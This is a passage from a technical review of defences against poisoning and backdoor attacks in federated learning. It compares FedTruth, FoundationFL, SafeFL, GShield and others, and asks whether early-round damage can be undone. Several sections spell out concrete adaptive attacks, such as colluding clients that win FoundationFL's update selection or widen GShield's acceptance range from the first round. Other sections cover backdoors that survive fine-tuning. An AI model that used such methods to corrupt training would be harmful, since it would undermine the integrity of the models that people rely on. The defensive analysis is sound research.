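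This reply is limited because the attack was an ordinary backdoor and the clients could retrain the whole network. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken or erase simple backdoors, but lists several backdoors designed to survive it and others that stay inactive until fine-tuning activates them. Inspection may also miss backdoors. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Kurita and colleagues found that poisoned pretrained models could be hard to tell from clean ones and could stay poisoned after fine-tuning.

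Freezing most of the network makes this problem worse. It prevents malicious clients from changing the earlier layers, but also prevents honest clients from overwriting a backdoor already there. One of the attacks in *Poison-then-Hide* targets layers that developers are likely to freeze. If the pretrained model were compromised, FedBaF would mix its weights back into the global model in every round, though less strongly as training continued. CLIP-Fed depends on two outside models, CLIP to correct the global model and a generative model to supply the images. Gai and colleagues assume that CLIP is free of backdoors and, unlike Li, Wu and Wang, did not test what happens if an attacker tampers with the generated images.

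## Building the first reference without outside data

Clean datasets and pretrained models come from outside the group of clients and may be unavailable, unrepresentative or compromised. Some researchers therefore build the reference from the clients' own updates or from the record of the training run. Their main argument is that organisations choose federated learning because nobody can gather the data in one place. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, point out that a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed, so it cannot tell whether a clean sample matches them. They add that holding such a sample may breach the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, object that a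 server with its own training data acts as an extra client, which changes the standard protocol.

A method without outside data is also easy to add to an existing system, because the clients' work doesn't change and the server doesn't need to collect any data. But in the first round the server has only a randomly initialized model and the clients' replies, so the method has to rely on some assumption about the clients.

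### The limit at half the clients

Suppose 100 hospitals train a model to sort scans into classes 0 and 1. Fifty use 1 for diseased scans and fifty use 1 for healthy scans. One group is honest and the other has deliberately swapped its labels. The server has no labelled scans of its own.

The argument that the server cannot reliably pick the honest group has four premises. First, malicious clients can train exactly as instructed on any data they choose. Second, as far as the server knows, an honest client might hold the same data. Third, there are as many malicious clients as honest ones. Fourth, the server decides using only the messages it receives, though it may make random choices.

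Under these premises, the server receives the same 100 updates in the first round whichever group is honest. It therefore builds the same $w_1$ in both cases or, if it chooses at random, draws $w_1$ from the same distribution. The clients then start the second round from the same model and again send the same updates. This continues in every later round, so more rounds do not help the server tell which group is honest. If the server picks the first group with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ when that group is honest and $1-p$ when the other group is, so no rule can be right more than half the time in both cases.

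The problem is worse when most clients are malicious. In a task with more classes, attackers who outnumber the honest clients two to one can split into two groups, each as large as the honest group and with its own consistent labelling. The server must then choose among three equally plausible groups.

A server can avoid the limit only if one of the premises does not hold. If most clients are known to be honest, the server can follow the larger group. If it has a few correctly labelled scans, it can test which group's models classify them correctly. If the first ten rounds are known to be free of attackers, it can learn the right labelling from those rounds. A defence can also be built on the assumption that attackers will not imitate honest clients so closely, but then it works only against attackers who fit the assumption.

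Suppose 60 clients hold common data and the other 40 send quite different updates. Assuming an honest majority justifies keeping the 60, but it doesn't establish whether discarding the 40 would remove an attack or part of what the model should learn. Ebron, Zhang and Yang start from this problem in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model* and try to give unusual updates less weight without removing them.

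The server must also be able to recognise the majority, which is hardest when training starts from random weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates on non-IID data were then almost at right angles to one another, so colluding attackers can form the most obvious group even when they are outnumbered.

### Estimating the true update in each round

FedTruth, the method of Ebron and colleagues, assumes that fewer than half of each round's clients are malicious. The server starts with a simple average of the updates as its estimate $g^*$ of the true update. It then measures each update's distance $d_k$ from the estimate, gives closer updates more weight, and takes the weighted average as its new estimate. In one version the weights are inversely proportional to distance:

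$$g^* \leftarrow \frac{\sum_k g_k/d_k}{\sum_k 1/d_k}$$

The server repeats this until the estimate settles, usually 5 to 40 times, and then adds the final estimate to the global model. In the earlier example with nine updates of +1 and one of −59, the estimate starts at −5, moves to 0.27 and then 0.92, and approaches +1.

When $d_k$ is ordinary distance, this version of FedTruth is Weiszfeld's algorithm, an old method for finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. RFA, an earlier defence described in *GShield*, uses a smoothed form of the same algorithm, so this version of FedTruth is similar to older methods.

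FedTruth carries only the global model from one round to the next. Unlike in Robust-FL, a bad first estimate cannot directly distort the second, and a client gains nothing by behaving well in earlier rounds. In contrast, according to Ebron and colleagues, RobustFed, an earlier method of the same family, weights each client by a reliability score from the previous round, so an attacker can earn a high score in one round and use it to do damage in the next.

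In tests on non-IID MNIST with ten clients per round, FedTruth withstood three malicious clients that multiplied their updates by ten. With four, training slowed, but accuracy still reached 80% after 100 rounds. FLTrust, which had clean data, was not affected. A backdoor attack that used unusual handwritten digits from a Swedish archive had a final success rate below 10% against FedTruth, compared with about 20% against FLTrust. When 95% of each client's data came from a single class, three malicious clients were enough to slow FedTruth's training and lower its accuracy. Ebron and colleagues explain that some honest clients then perform poorly and spoil the estimate.

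The geometry of a random start can defeat the inverse-distance version even when most clients are honest, but these attackers did not try to exploit it. Suppose six honest clients send updates of length 1, all at right angles, and four colluders send the same very long vector in the direction opposite to the honest average. The estimate settles at the negative of the honest average, so the model moves the right distance in the opposite direction. If the six honest updates were identical, the estimate would settle on them despite the colluders.

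Ebron and colleagues give a flawed proof that such damage is limited. They claim that if fewer than half the clients are malicious, the combined update is never further from the honest average than the greatest distance between two honest updates. But one step of the proof replaces a maximum over all updates with a maximum over the honest ones, which is not valid when malicious updates lie far away. The claim itself is also false for the inverse-distance version. With ten honest updates of length 1 at right angles to each other and nine colluders as before, the greatest distance between honest updates is 1.41, but the estimate settles 1.96 from the honest average.

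### Adding copies of one client's update

FoundationFL, a method by Fang and colleagues, keeps the standard median or trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values of each parameter), but the server also adds updates of its own. They call these updates synthetic, though each is an exact copy of one client's update.

To choose that client, the server first finds the largest and smallest value of each parameter among all the updates. It collects these into two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$, and scores each client by its distance from the nearer one:

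$$s_k = \min\big(\lVert g_k - g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert g_k - g_{\min}\rVert\big)$$

The client with the highest score is the furthest from the extremes. The server normally adds copies of that client's update equal to half the number of clients, so 100 clients give 150 updates. It then applies the median or trimmed mean to all of them. The copies make the collection more uniform, which should make it harder for malicious updates to blend in with varied honest ones.

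With 20 of 100 clients malicious on CIFAR-10, an attack designed to defeat the median raised the median's error rate from 25% to 84%. With the copies added, the error rate was 23% without the attack and 24% with it. An enlarged backdoor succeeded on 96% of targeted images against the median alone and on 2% with FoundationFL. On MNIST, when each client held only four of the ten digits, FoundationFL's error rate was at most 11% under any of the attacks tested.

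On the usual MNIST split, error rates stayed at or below 12% with up to 45% malicious clients. With 50% malicious clients, under an attack designed to defeat Krum, they rose to 27% with the median and 64% with the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues consider such a large share of malicious clients unrealistic.

In the first round, FoundationFL relies on the majority, but it also adds 50 copies of one client's update, and that client may be malicious. When Fang and colleagues applied the selected update alone, without a median or trimmed mean, the error rate on MNIST reached 91% under two of the attacks. The median usually protects the server from a bad selection, but only while the copies and the other malicious updates are a minority.

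A coordinated attacker could overcome this with far fewer than half the clients. Two colluders could send enormous updates, one positive in every parameter and the other negative, which would set both extreme vectors. The highest score would then go to an update whose components sum to zero. The other colluders could all send the same harmful vector, adjusted to sum to zero. With 28 malicious clients out of 100, 26 would send this vector and the server would add 50 more copies of it. These would make up 76 of the 150 updates, so the median would be exactly the attacker's vector.

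A limit on the length of updates would make this harder. But Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's rule and all the updates, which is enough to predict the copies. None of their 12 attacks is designed to win the selection this way, so they show robustness to 45% malicious clients only for the attacks they tested.

FoundationFL's convergence theorem does not close the gap either, because it assumes that the server makes its synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' combined data. FoundationFL is meant to avoid needing such a dataset and does not use one, so the theorem applies to a different defence.

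### Making test data from the first global models

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* proposes SafeFL, which uses the early rounds of training to make a substitute for clean data. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the largest group. The server saves the resulting sequence of global models.

The server then creates 100 artificial examples so that training on them would reproduce this sequence. It picks a saved model at random, trains it on the artificial examples for 15 steps, and compares the result with the model saved 15 rounds later. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce the difference, and repeats the process 5,000 to 10,000 times. The examples only have to produce a low loss in honest models and a high loss in malicious ones, so they need not look like the clients' data.

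From then on, the server computes the loss of every client's model on these examples. One version of SafeFL keeps the models whose loss is at or below the median. The other sorts the losses into groups and keeps the models in the largest group. With 30% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the grouping version classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly under six attacks, and at least 95% when the malicious share rose to 40%. FLTrust classified between 70% and 88% correctly under the same six attacks.

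The figures for the median version are hard to reconcile with its rule, however. When all 100 clients are honest, the rule should flag about half of them, as the paper acknowledges, so about 50% of its classifications should be correct, but the paper reports 94%. The experiments either used a different rule or measured something else, so the detection figures are less reliable evidence.

In the first round, SafeFL trusts the largest group of models, even if that group contains only a minority of the clients. If honest clients split into three groups of 20 because their data differ, 40 attackers with similar models would form the largest group. The server makes its artificial examples only once, so a mistake that lasted through the opening rounds would become part of the permanent reference. Models that furthered the attack might then have a low loss on those examples.

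The experiments partly address this danger, because the attackers were active from the first round onward. Detection improved as the saved sequence got longer and levelled off at about 25 models, so the server cannot cut the opening period to a few rounds without weakening detection. Attackers who behave well during this period help the defence, because the server then makes its examples from clean models. SafeFL also judges every client again in each round, so behaving well early does not protect an attacker later.

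### Forecasting each client's model

FLANDERS, the method of Gabrielli and colleagues, is meant to work even when malicious clients far outnumber honest ones. In each round, the server puts each client's model in a column of a table. It forecasts this table from those of earlier rounds and treats clients as malicious if their models differ greatly from the forecast. It then combines the remaining models using an ordinary or robust averaging rule.

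This approach assumes that honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues tested that assumption by following one honest and one malicious client over 50 rounds on MNIST. They measured how much information each model gave about the same client's next model. The honest client was significantly more predictable than the malicious one under all four attacks they tried.

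However, to imitate a perfect filter, they assumed that the server had removed all malicious influence from the global model before every round. The test therefore shows that honest clients are predictable once the defence already works, but not that they would be predictable in a run that attackers had influenced from the start.

The attacks are also limited to malicious clients that train honestly and then perturb the finished model, for instance by adding random noise. A client that flips its labels but otherwise trains as instructed should produce a sequence of models about as smooth as an honest client's. FLANDERS can therefore work when malicious clients exceed the limit of one half only because it assumes that they do not behave like honest clients with different data. If they do, FLANDERS, like any other method, cannot tell the two cases apart.

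The server may also have no past models from a client, because it usually selects only some clients in each round. Gabrielli and colleagues fill each gap with the current global model, as if the absent client had returned it unchanged. This does not affect the average, because the server averages only models it has received. But it gives new clients an artificial history, so an honest client with unusual data may seem to change suddenly when it sends its first real model.

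In the first round every client is new, so the server has no earlier client models to forecast from, and the starting model is random. If the server used $w_0$ in place of the missing forecasts here too, it could measure only how far each client had moved, which is the test that fails in Robust-FL. Forecasting can become useful only after several rounds, but the server must decide which clients to trust before then.

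The threat model makes client histories somewhat more useful than they might be in practice. The attacker corrupts a new random set of clients in each round, so a client may send honest models for a while and then a perturbed one, a change that should be easy to notice. But a client that attacks steadily from its first round has no honest past for the server to compare with its current models.

### Rounds assumed to be free of attackers

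GShield assumes that its first 5, 10 or 15 rounds are free of attackers. In each of these rounds, the server computes the cosine similarities between the last layers of the clients' gradients and divides the clients into two groups. It uses the larger and denser group to update the model, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores. After these rounds, it accepts a client with similarity score $s$ only if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

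The experiments followed this assumption, with label-flipping clients, between 5% and 25% of the total, joining only after the opening period. The other defences had the same clean rounds but did not use them to learn a profile. On darknet traffic, with 25% malicious clients and five clean rounds, the final model correctly recognised 76.8% of the attacked class with GShield and less than 0.3% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME. On a second set of network traffic, the figures were 83.7% for GShield and 53–60% for the others. The gain was smaller on photographs of clothing, where GShield reached 92.3% and the others 81–89%.

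Extending the clean period from 5 to 15 rounds did not reliably help. With 25% malicious clients, recognition of the attacked class rose to 91.2% on the second network dataset but fell to 62.3% on the darknet data.

GShield was tested against attackers who wait until the opening period ends, so waiting alone gives them no advantage. To evade detection, they would also have to keep their later updates within the learned range. The paper leaves such adaptive attackers, and colluding ones, to future work.

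Attackers present from the first round could do more damage, because they can widen that range. Suppose honest clients have an average similarity score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the server accepts anything within two standard deviations. It would reject a malicious client with a score of 0.2. But if attackers with an average score of 0.2 and the same standard deviation make up a fifth of the clients in the profile, the mean falls to 0.52 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.19. The server then accepts scores from about 0.14 to 0.90, which includes the average attacker's score of 0.2.

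GShield's grouping step keeps only the larger group, so it might remove the attackers before they enter the profile, although the experiments did not test this. The method would then depend on an honest majority instead of a clean period. When training starts from a random model with non-IID data, the two groups might mostly reflect differences in the clients' data rather than the attack.

The assumption of a clean start is most reasonable when the server can control who takes part. For example, a few hospitals that know one another could run the first rounds before admitting others. In an open system where anyone can enrol a phone, nobody can guarantee a clean start, and if the opening period is published, attackers know exactly when to take part.

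### Waiting before excluding anyone

A server can also let every client take part at first because it cannot yet judge them well. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, argue that starting detection too early excludes honest clients, while starting too late gives attackers time to do damage.

They tested this with ten clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their detector checks whether each client's model improves from one round to the next on a small validation set that the server holds, and removes clients that do not seem to be learning. It therefore needs some outside data, but the question of when to start applies to other detectors too.

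Malicious clients sent random numbers instead of trained models. In one attack, the same clients did so throughout. In another, they behaved honestly for a fixed number of rounds first. In a third, clients switched at random between honest and malicious behaviour. The table shows the global model's accuracy on MNIST at round 58, according to when detection began:

| Attack | No detection | From round 0 | From round 10 | From round 40 |
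|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Honest at first | 89% | 96% | 97% | 90% |
| Random switching | 15% | 22% | 36% | 22% |

Starting detection at round 10 was best in all three cases, although by only one percentage point when attackers were honest at first. Under the constant attack, starting at round 0 left the model slightly worse than no detection. On CIFAR-10, waiting until round 10 raised accuracy by 13 points under the constant attack and 8 points when attackers were honest at first, but made no difference under random switching. Waiting until round 40 was two points better than round 10 when attackers were honest at first, but worse in the other two CIFAR-10 tests.

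These results support a short delay, but they give weaker support to the idea that it works by reducing false alarms. Al Mallah and colleagues reported the share of excluded clients that were malicious (precision) and the share of malicious clients that were excluded (recall). Under the constant attack on MNIST, precision was usually higher than recall when detection began at round 0, and usually lower when it began at round 10. The better start, round 10, was therefore associated with catching more attackers relative to false alarms, but not necessarily with raising fewer false alarms. A combined score that favours recall was almost the same for both starting times on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it was highest for round 10.

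The malicious clients drew random numbers from a distribution with a standard deviation of two million. Under plain averaging, one such update should ruin the model immediately, yet accuracy without detection was still 75% under the constant attack. The attack was probably weaker than the paper describes, or the averaging reduced its effect more.

Behaving honestly at first does little to help a client evade this detector, because the detector compares each client's performance with its own recent past. If a client suddenly switches to random numbers, its error jumps, however long it has behaved well. The experiments did not cover a subtler attacker, who could keep improving on the validation set while planting a backdoor.

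All ten clients also had copies of the same training set. With non-IID data, an honest client's error on the server's examples could vary much more in the early rounds. A detector might then have to wait more than ten rounds to avoid excluding that client, which would give attackers more unprotected rounds to influence the model.

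## Whether mistakes in the first rounds can be undone

The unprotected rounds matter less if later training can undo mistakes made in them. In that case, a server can start from random weights and correct the model once it has a working reference. If the mistakes last, the first model matters more than anything the server does later, and a seed is worth the effort of obtaining it.

A mistake can persist in the model's weights, for example as a backdoor that survives many rounds of honest training. It can also persist in the reference, which then continues to favour malicious clients, or in the server's decisions about which clients to exclude. Most experiments have studied the weights.

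### Critical learning periods

Yan, Wang and Li (2021) argue in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* that the first rounds limit how good a model can ever become. The term "critical learning period" comes from biology, where a lack of sensory input early in life can impair an animal permanently. The paper's main experiments used 64 clients, with 12 chosen at random to train in each round. The clients trained either ResNet-18, a standard image network, or a smaller five-layer network, on data from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each client used only part of its data, such as 30%, for the first $M$ rounds and all of it afterwards.

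In experiments that withheld some training data at first, final accuracy stayed well below that of a run with all the data throughout if the full data returned as late as round 20 (in some settings, between rounds 20 and 50). Further training did not close the gap, whether the data was IID or non-IID. The experiments included no attackers, and an honest client with too little data still pushes the model in a roughly useful direction, so the results apply to poisoning only by analogy.

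The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain much of the effect. It fell by 3% per round, so even if training ran forever, the rounds from 50 onward would contribute only about 22% of the total step size, and those from 100 onward about 5%. Data that arrived late could therefore do little to change the model. Yan and colleagues still found the effect with constant learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, but both are much lower than the 0.01 at which their main runs started.

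Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this explanation with centralised training on CIFAR-10. Pawlak first trained the network on either heavily degraded images or only 1,000 clean ones, then for 160 passes over the full clean dataset. Both starts lowered final accuracy. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value when switching to the full dataset, the drop in accuracy from the small subset disappeared, and the drop from the degraded images nearly did. The damage therefore seems to last mainly because later steps are too small to undo it.

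Pawlak's results also suggest that a server could reduce the model's final accuracy by training too long on a small seed. Long training on 1,000 clean images reduced final accuracy more than the image corruptions did. Robust-FL's ten passes over ten images are probably too few to have this effect. In another test, Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes. Errors were concentrated in those classes, even when overall accuracy stayed high, and resetting the learning rate helped less. An early attack on a single class might have a similar effect.

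*Warming Up for Zeroth-Order Federated Pre-Training with Low Resource Clients* (2025) also found lower accuracy when some clients' data was added to the training too late. But it fixed the total at 500 rounds, so adding the data later also left fewer rounds to learn from it.

Later work has built both a defence and an attack around the critical period. The defence, *DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), treats a round as critical if the clients' gradients have grown by at least 5% since the previous round. In critical rounds the server removes every client it flags as malicious, and in other rounds it only reduces their weight. In every test, an eighth of each round's clients were malicious, and DeFL lost less accuracy than FLTrust. But raising the threshold to as much as 50%, so that fewer rounds counted as critical, did not significantly reduce accuracy. Removing flagged clients in the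 early rounds therefore seems to have helped little more than reducing their weight would have.

*Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks concentrated in the early critical period reduced accuracy by up to 6.85 times as much as the same attacks spread evenly across training, with fewer malicious clients on average. However, the attackers remained active in later rounds, so this result does not show that the early damage would have lasted if they had stopped.

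### Attacks that stop early

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested the question more directly by ending an attack partway through training. For the first 75 of 200 rounds, five of the 50 clients relabelled one class as another, such as aeroplanes as birds. The server used plain averaging, and the clients held IID data from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs.

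While the attack lasted, the model recognised fewer images of the attacked class, but it recovered quickly afterwards and ended at roughly the same level as a model that had never been attacked. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, recovery took another 50 to 100 rounds. Attacks at the end of training did more harm. When at least one malicious client took part in the last round, recognition of the attacked class averaged 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when none did.

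The early attack was mild, though. The server chose five clients per round, so about 58% of the attacked rounds would have included no malicious client. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a harsher attack in which malicious clients were more likely to be chosen than honest ones during the first 120 rounds. Clean training again corrected the model. The effects of attacks later in training could last 30 to 50 rounds.

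Backdoors also fade faster when they are planted early. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor planted in a word-prediction model in the very early rounds faded quickly, while one planted in the last tenth of training lasted a long time. The paper's explanation is that the early model is still learning patterns common to all clients, while later updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data. If so, early updates would overwrite more of the model.

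The size of the server's own step also affects how long a backdoor lasts. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that when the server applied a larger share of each round's combined update, backdoors took hold more easily and quickly but also faded faster once the attack stopped.

### Damage that honest training does not correct

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *FL-WBC*. They found that once an attack has affected the global model, its effect remains in later rounds even without further attacks. In their experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which five of the ten participating clients were malicious. The attackers wanted the model to mislabel one or ten specific images.

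To measure how long the effect of an attack on a single image lasted, Sun and colleagues counted the rounds until the model's confidence in the false label fell below 50%. This took more than ten rounds under both the median and the trimmed mean. For ten images, they counted the rounds until the share misclassified fell below the model's ordinary error rate, which usually took five to nine rounds. Because a new attack came every ten rounds on average, they could not track the damage for much longer or establish whether it could be permanent.

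Their explanation of why damage persists is more general. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the global model's weights and what they would have been without the attack. If a single honest client trains the model after the attack, their estimate reduces to

$$\delta_t \approx \prod_i (I-\eta H_i)\,\delta_{t-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the matrix $H_i$ describes how the client's loss curves at local step $i$. With several clients, the server averages this product over them. In a direction where the curvature is $h$, each step multiplies the damage by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $h = 1$, 100 steps leave 37% of it. If the loss is flat in that direction, $h$ is zero and all of the damage remains, because moving the model back would not improve its predictions on the client's data. In their experiments, effective attacks did lie almost entirely in such flat directions.

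This could also explain why the effect of flipped labels fades faster than some backdoors do. Honest clients have many correctly labelled images of aeroplanes, so a model that labels aeroplanes as birds has a high loss on their data. But these clients have no images with the attacker's trigger, so their loss may hardly depend on how the model responds to the trigger. Raj P V and colleagues report that backdoors in federated meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, can survive even fine-tuning on clean data.

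The same analysis shows a weakness in theorems that guarantee recovery from any starting point. FLTrust's theorem, for example, assumes a loss that curves upward in every direction, so it doesn't cover damage along flat directions, which is the damage most likely to last.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues have honest clients add random noise to the weights that can change with little effect on their own loss. With the right amount of noise, this removed the effect of the single-image attack within one round on IID data and within five rounds on non-IID data, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

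### Repairing the model once the attackers are known

If a server has identified the malicious clients, it can restart training without them, which removes the damage but requires the remaining clients to repeat all their work. It usually cannot just return to an earlier model, because the start of the attack is unknown. If the attack began in the first round, only the random starting model is clean.

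Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce that work by reusing the history of the first run. The server stores every global model and every client's update. After the attackers have been removed, it draws a new starting model and estimates what each remaining client would send:

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the client's stored update from the same round of the first run, $\bar w$ is the global model the client received in that round, and $\hat w$ is the new global model. The term $H(\hat w - \bar w)$, where $H$ is the estimated curvature, corrects for the difference between the two models. When the server reapplied the honest clients' old updates without this correction, the resulting model did little better than random guessing.

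To estimate the curvature, the server compares exact updates from the new run with the stored ones. It requests exact updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. It also requests one whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. On MNIST, this came to roughly 220 of 2,000 rounds. With 40 of 100 clients malicious, a backdoor succeeded on every targeted image before recovery. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with an overall error rate of 7%. Full retraining achieved the same figures, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients.

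Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, found FedRecover less effective. In their MNIST test, after an attack on overall accuracy, FedRecover reached 92.7% accuracy in 790 seconds, while retraining reached 97.8% in 406 seconds. Their clients made five passes over their data in each round, while FedRecover's usually trained on one small batch, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

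Zhao and colleagues' own method, FAUN, repairs the poisoned model without a restart. The server averages the malicious clients' last ten updates, adjusts the result using a small clean dataset, and removes it from the model over about ten rounds while the honest clients continue training. (As printed, the formula moves the model towards a higher loss on the clean data, so it probably has a sign error.) On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining, and the success rate of a separate backdoor attack fell from 88.2% to 1.3%. Zhao and colleagues think accuracy recovered mainly because the honest clients continued training. This is good evidence that damage to the weights is largely reversible once the attackers are gone. *FedTrident* (2026), which also subtracts an excluded client's past updates, notes that the correction is smaller if the server makes it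 early, because each model influences all later updates.

All three repair methods require a list of the malicious clients. When the detector made mistakes, FedRecover was generally about as accurate as retraining, except under plain averaging when the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers. But retraining with the same faulty list would also include the missed attackers and leave out the wrongly flagged honest clients, so matching its accuracy does not guarantee a good model.

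### When the reference stays biased

In the experiments where the model recovered, the attackers stopped or the server removed them. If the server's reference is biased, the attackers may continue and the server may not remove them. In the one-number example, the malicious clients had brought the weight to about −2.3 after three rounds. If they then left, the honest clients would bring it back to about 8.5, close to their optimum of +10, in another 20 rounds. If they stayed, Robust-FL would keep selecting them and the weight would go on falling. The model could still recover, but this feedback loop would prevent the honest clients from correcting it.

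How long the bias lasts should therefore depend on how the server makes its reference. In Robust-FL, old models lose their influence within a few rounds, so the bias lasts only while malicious clients keep renewing it. A mistake in SafeFL's artificial examples or GShield's profile of normal behaviour could remain after the attackers have left, because both stay fixed after the opening rounds. With FLTrust, an early mistake can affect later references only through the global model. These conclusions follow from the methods' rules. There seems to be no experiment that corrupts a reference in the first rounds and measures how long the bias lasts.

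A server that gets a reliable reference only later may also have less to detect, even though waiting otherwise gives it better evidence about each client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes a backdoor's effect on client updates as rising quickly, peaking and then fading. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it gives the attacker's answer on triggered examples, so training on those examples changes it very little. Updates from affected clients then look much like clean ones, although the backdoor is still in the model.

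### When the server excludes the wrong clients

Whether a wrongly excluded client can return depends on the server's rules. Robust-FL and FLTrust judge every client again in each round, so an honest client can return as soon as the reference improves. Permanent exclusion is riskier. In the test by Rahman and colleagues, it removed almost every honest client even though there was no attacker. *Defending Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Aloran, 2024) describes a similar problem in FLDetector, which divides clients into two groups even when two is the wrong number. It then removes some honest clients, and the model loses their data.

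DeFL uses a less drastic alternative, which is to keep a record of each client's inspections. The server gives each client a weight of $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ start at 1. It adds 1 to $a$ whenever the client passes inspection and 1 to $b$ whenever the client is flagged. An honest client flagged in its first round has a weight of 1/3, but after passing nine more inspections its weight is 10/12. DeFL wrongly flagged between 1% and 9% of honest clients, so most would soon regain nearly full weight.

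The research on critical learning periods applies more directly to excluding honest clients than to poisoning, because exclusion withholds their data from the model. Pawlak's results suggest that the model can still learn from an excluded client's data if the client returns before the learning rate has fallen too far, or if the server raises the rate again. On non-IID data, the harm could be greater than in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, where every client kept part of its data. Excluding a few clients could remove nearly every example of a class, and neither FedRecover nor FAUN would restore those examples, because both leave out every client on the server's list.

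## How much clean data is needed and how closely it must match the clients' data

A server can avoid many wrongful exclusions if it judges every client in every round against good clean data. But the server may have too few examples, or its examples may be poisoned or unlike the clients' own. Researchers have varied the number of examples and the mix of classes, but have rarely tested clean data from a different source than the clients' data.

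### How many examples a server needs

Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on non-IID MNIST. A hundred examples were enough to withstand all the attacks they tested, and larger sets reduced the error rate and the backdoor's success only slightly. But 100 examples were far too few to train a good model alone, giving an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% with the clients' updates.

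A small set can be enough because a reference only has to point roughly the right way. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and a single example's gradient typically lies 10 away from it, in a largely random direction. The average over $n$ examples then has a cosine with the true gradient of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+100/n}}$$

The reference's cosine is 0.71 for 100 examples, 0.91 for 500 and 0.98 for 3,000. A cosine of 0.71 is enough to easily distinguish an honest update from its reverse, but a model trained on those 100 examples would overfit them.

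FLTrust's individual references are noisier than this because, in the MNIST runs, the server used a random batch of only 32 root examples per round, whatever the size of the root set. These errors vary from round to round and partly cancel out. A larger root set reduces only the errors that recur in every round, which may be why using more than 100 examples helped so little.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* calls BR-DRAG's 3,000 root examples a typical size and cites FLTrust, but FLTrust's default was 100. The gap per class is smaller on CIFAR-100, where 3,000 examples come to 30 per class, than on CIFAR-10, where they come to 300 and FLTrust had about 10. BR-DRAG's accuracy fell as its root set shrank from 6,000 examples to 2,000. It probably needs more data because it mixes the reference into the client updates, and so into the model. At the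 setting used in the experiments, an honest update with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the reference becomes 40% reference. FLTrust never adds the reference to the model, and Robust-FL needed its 10 or 20 examples only for the first model.

### Judging models on a handful of examples

A server that tests clients' models on its own data can measure their accuracy only roughly if it has few examples. A model that classifies 20% of all images correctly will often score between 16% and 24% on a sample of 100, and in the first rounds the accuracies of honest and malicious models may differ by less than that.

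In the fifth round of a CIFAR-10 run under attack, the measure proposed in *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated the clients' models more clearly with only 10 images, one per class, than accuracy did with 100. The measure is calculated from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that its earlier layers produce for each image, rather than from its final answers. A good model should give images of different classes very different embeddings.

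The server scales each embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine between every pair. These cosines form a ten-by-ten table called a Gram matrix, with ones on the diagonal. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the ten embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the score is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and if they are identical, it is 10. In each round, the server discards the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

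FedGraM's accuracy on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 stayed between 72% and 74% under three attacks, with 5% to 15% of the clients malicious. A defence that removes the models that most increase the error on the server's data reached 48.5% in its worst test, where FedGraM reached 73.1%.

But an attacker who knows the rule can defeat it. Wu and colleagues had malicious clients train their models to spread all embeddings apart regardless of class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nearly IID data fell to 22%. Applying a trimmed mean to the models that passed the check restored it to 72%, but a trimmed mean works only if most of those models come from honest clients.

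REFD, a defence that Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, propose, also avoids measuring accuracy. They designed it against attackers who have no real data and train on synthetic images made with the help of the global model. The server runs each client's model on a reference dataset with equal numbers of every class. It computes a balance value $B$, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of images the model assigns to each class, and a confidence value $V$, the average probability the model gives to its chosen class. It combines them as

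$$D = \frac{2BV}{B+V}$$

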